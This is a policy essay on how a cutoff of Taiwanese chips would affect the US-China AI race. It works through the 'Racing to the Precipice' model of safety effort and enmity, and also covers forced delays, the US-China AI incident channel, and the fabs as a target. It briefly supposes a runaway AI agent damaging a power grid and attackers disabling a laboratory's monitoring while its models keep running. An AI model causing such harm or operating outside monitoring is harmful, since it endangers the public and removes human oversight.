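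The American lead in installed chips would matter most if AI systems began doing most AI research soon after the cutoff. The country with more chips could run more AI researchers, and three years might be far too long for China to wait. If progress remained gradual, the slower erosion shown in the table would matter more.

### A model of racing and caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how rivalry affects caution. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, μ, which measures how good it is at building AI. Each team then chooses a safety effort, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

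The winner's safety effort, *s*, is also the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster, so a winner with *s* = 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with zero enmity doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

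In a simple example, two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 0.8 for the leader and 0.5 for the follower, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety effort of 0.6, its score is 0.8 minus 0.6, or 0.2. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety effort to just under 0.3. Winning that way is worth about 0.3 to the follower. Losing is also worth 0.3, because the follower values a rival's safe victory at 0.5 and the leader's victory has a 60% chance of being safe. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake.

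If the leader were any more careful, the follower would gain by cutting corners and passing it. The leader's safety effort is therefore its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1:

*s* = lead ÷ *e* = 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6

With enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 40%. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety effort falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. If enmity stays at 0.5 but the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance is 80%, while a lead of 0.5 or more lets the leader be completely safe. In this model, a Taiwan crisis that let China catch up would be dangerous because American laboratories would have less room for caution, regardless of China's own safety standards.

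### What a crisis would change in the model

The effect of the number of teams is easiest to see when no team knows any capability, including its own. Then every team chooses

*s* = μ ÷ (*n* × *e*)

again up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams. With μ = 1, five teams and an enmity of 0.5, the safety effort is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. With two teams it falls to zero. But if the crisis also doubles enmity, two teams have a 50% chance of disaster and five have 80%.

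Only the product of the number of teams (*n*) and enmity (*e*) matters here, so halving *n* exactly cancels a doubling of *e*. A shortage that drove start-ups out of business would barely change *n*, because few of them are contenders to build the most capable AI. A government could reduce *n* a lot by merging its country's laboratories into one project, but would probably do so only when enmity was already very high.

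There are signs of high enmity even without a war. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Taken literally, this would put *e* close to 1. But political speeches are a poor measure of *e*, and Bessent was about to propose cooperation on AI safety to China.

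In a crisis, each side would also know less about the other. Researchers would stop visiting, companies would publish less and governments would hide their data centres. Armstrong and colleagues' main finding is that more information makes races more dangerous. The table shows results from their equations for two teams with μ = 1, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 |
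|---|---|---|
| Neither capability, including their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 56% | 67% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

The risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that knows it is weak has little to lose by skimping on safety. But laboratories would still know their own capabilities in a crisis, so it would move them from the bottom row, where teams know each other's capabilities as well as their own, towards the middle row, where each knows only its own. At moderate enmity, that shift raises the risk of disaster. It lowers the risk when differences in capability matter more. With μ = 3 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is about 15% if each team knows only its own capability and 30% if both teams know both capabilities.

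Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) explain in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* why the effect can go either way. In their model, a higher score makes victory more likely but doesn't guarantee it. They call a race more decisive if a small advantage greatly increases the chance of winning, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Revealing capabilities makes the race safer when it discourages a rival that learns it is far behind. But two rivals that learn they are nearly level have a strong reason to cut corners on safety.

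Secrecy would do the most harm while the United States had a large lead that China couldn't see, because China might take risks in a race it had little chance of winning. If the two were close, publishing exact measures of their progress could make both more reckless. If a crisis first hid the gap and then slowly closed it, the greater danger would shift from secrecy to publishing those measures.

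Scarce chips might also increase the speed a laboratory gains by skipping safety tests, because tests and experiments would compete for the same fixed stock. In the model this resembles a lower μ, because cutting corners then matters more than skill. With two ignorant teams and an enmity of 1, lowering μ from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 75%.

These percentages are useful only for comparison. The model has a single race with a single winner, and each team makes one choice about safety. Real laboratories can learn from a failure, slow down later or agree on rules, and a government can force them to test. Real AI can also cause a disaster before anybody has won. Safety measures don't always slow a project down, as DuPont's spare fuel channels at Hanford showed. The model also uses one number for enmity, so it can't represent American laboratories that compete fiercely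 with one another but would all rather lose to an American rival than to a Chinese one.

### Would a forced delay make AI safer?

A delay that held back every team equally would change nothing in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because only the gaps between teams matter. The hope that a delay would help depends on people outside the race being able to use the time, which the model omits.

Losing Taiwan's fabs might put AI developers 12 to 18 months behind by the time other countries restored supply. If the time horizon of AI agents normally grows tenfold a year, researchers could study agents that handle eight-hour tasks for at least a year longer before they faced ones that handle eighty-hour tasks. Legislators could also catch up a little. California passed its safety law SB 53 within a year, but the European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law in force.

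A chip cutoff also avoids the usual objection to a voluntary pause. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many supporters of tight export controls think the United States can pace its own AI development only if something slows China too. A cutoff would slow both countries without a treaty or inspectors. But American growth would fall by more than China's, so people who wanted to pace frontier development might argue for speeding it up instead.

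Several things could offset the benefit of a delay. Laboratories would keep improving their methods with the chips they had, and on the earlier estimates they would still make about five months of ordinary progress in the first year of a severe shortage. The safety researchers who were supposed to use the extra time would also be short of compute. In a war, officials would have little attention for AI rules, and both governments would have strong reasons to classify the results that outside researchers needed.

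Sabotage is another danger. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage a rival that comes close to a monopoly on superintelligent AI, starting with espionage and cyberattacks and perhaps ending with strikes on data centres. They think this threat could keep everyone cautious. The threat would deter less once a war had begun, and a laboratory under attack might move its work to hidden sites and let fewer people see it. The danger would be greater if attackers disabled a laboratory's monitoring but left its models running.

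The other common worry is that AI progress would surge when chip supplies resumed. This could happen after a short blockade if TSMC kept making chips and stored them. Releasing three months of stored chips would enlarge the world's stock by about a quarter almost immediately. A longer blockade couldn't add much more to the stockpile, because the fabs would run out of power or materials. If other countries instead took 20 months to restore supply to its old level and then expanded it at the old rate, the world's stock would grow about 2.3-fold in the following year, slightly less than in a normal year.

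A surge in methods is more likely. During the shortage, labs would test ideas on small models, then apply all the successful ones to the first large training run they had enough chips for. Something like this may explain OpenAI's sudden improvement in pretraining in 2026. Such a jump is harder to oversee than the same progress spread over several models, because evaluators have no intermediate model in which they could notice a problem.

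A three-month blockade therefore looks particularly bad for safety. It would delay AI research by three months at most if the fabs kept working, and could damage relations for years. A permanent loss of Taiwan's fabs would delay research for much longer, but it would almost certainly come from a war that left few people free to use the extra time. A delay would be most useful after a crisis that frightened both governments and ended without fighting. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August.

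### The American-Chinese talks on AI

The United States and China now have a channel on AI that a crisis could break or make more valuable. They held a planned dialogue in September 2026, after agreeing in May on the importance of safety measures. Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Greer said export controls on chips were not up for discussion.

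The Chinese side confirmed through China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) that AI had come up, but didn't immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. It accepted less than a week later, when both governments announced at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

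Bessent described the plan in more detail in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two countries would share their methods for testing advanced models and alert each other directly to serious incidents. Neither government has promised to slow down. In September, China's foreign ministry dismissed calls to slow frontier models, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

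Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it is a statement of principle, and nobody has described how either side would check it. Trump and Xi are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

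Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that at the same meeting Xi called for AI to stay under human control and told the American side to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major setbacks in relations. China has acted on such warnings before. When US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on five other subjects, including climate change. High-level military talks resumed only after a summit in November 2023. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

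A visit and some arms sales caused those breaks, so the new AI dialogue would be unlikely to survive a blockade in its present form. The exchange of testing methods would probably end first, because it needs regular meetings and some trust. An incident alert needs only a working telephone, and each side would have a selfish reason to keep it, because a runaway AI agent that damaged a power grid during a blockade could easily look like an attack. A call explaining the accident might help if the other side believed it.

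### The fabs as a target and a deterrent

Fear of losing the AI race could become a reason to strike Taiwan's fabs. A Chinese leader who agreed with Bessent that nothing else matters might want to deny the chips to the United States even if China gained none. Destroying the fabs would stop most growth in American compute, while China would lose few AI chips that it could otherwise buy.

Striking the fabs is a poor plan for a government that is afraid of losing soon, because the effects are slow. Every installed chip would keep running, and the United States would still have about seven times China's stock. After a year, American laboratories would be only seven to eleven months behind their old schedule. If Beijing thought American AI was months away from improving itself, it would have to attack data centres on American soil, which is a much larger risk. Destroying the fabs makes more sense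 for a government that expects the race to last for years, but that government would also have time to try alternatives, such as building more Chinese fabs.

The usual argument that China will show restraint is that Taiwan's chip industry acts as a "silicon shield", because China would hurt itself by attacking a supplier it needs. Lawfare points out that American export controls may be weakening the shield by cutting China off from the best Taiwanese chips. China is weakening it too. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips they may buy with a licence, as they try to develop their own.

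What remains of Taiwan's "silicon shield" depends mostly on China's need for ordinary chips. Chinese factories still use them in phones, cars and machinery, so China's economy is more exposed to a shortage than America's. That exposure should restrain a Chinese government worried about growth and employment, but it would have less effect on one that had decided AI would determine which country dominated the century.

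American dependence on Taiwan's chips also gives the United States a reason to prevent a war. The Council on Foreign Relations recommends that Washington use this dependence to make a business case for stability in Taiwan, both to Americans and to Beijing. The council doubts that new American chip factories will make a meaningful difference before the AI race reaches a decisive stage. If they did, China would be less tempted to strike Taiwan because a strike would do less damage to American AI, but the United States would also have less to lose by leaving Taiwan undefended.
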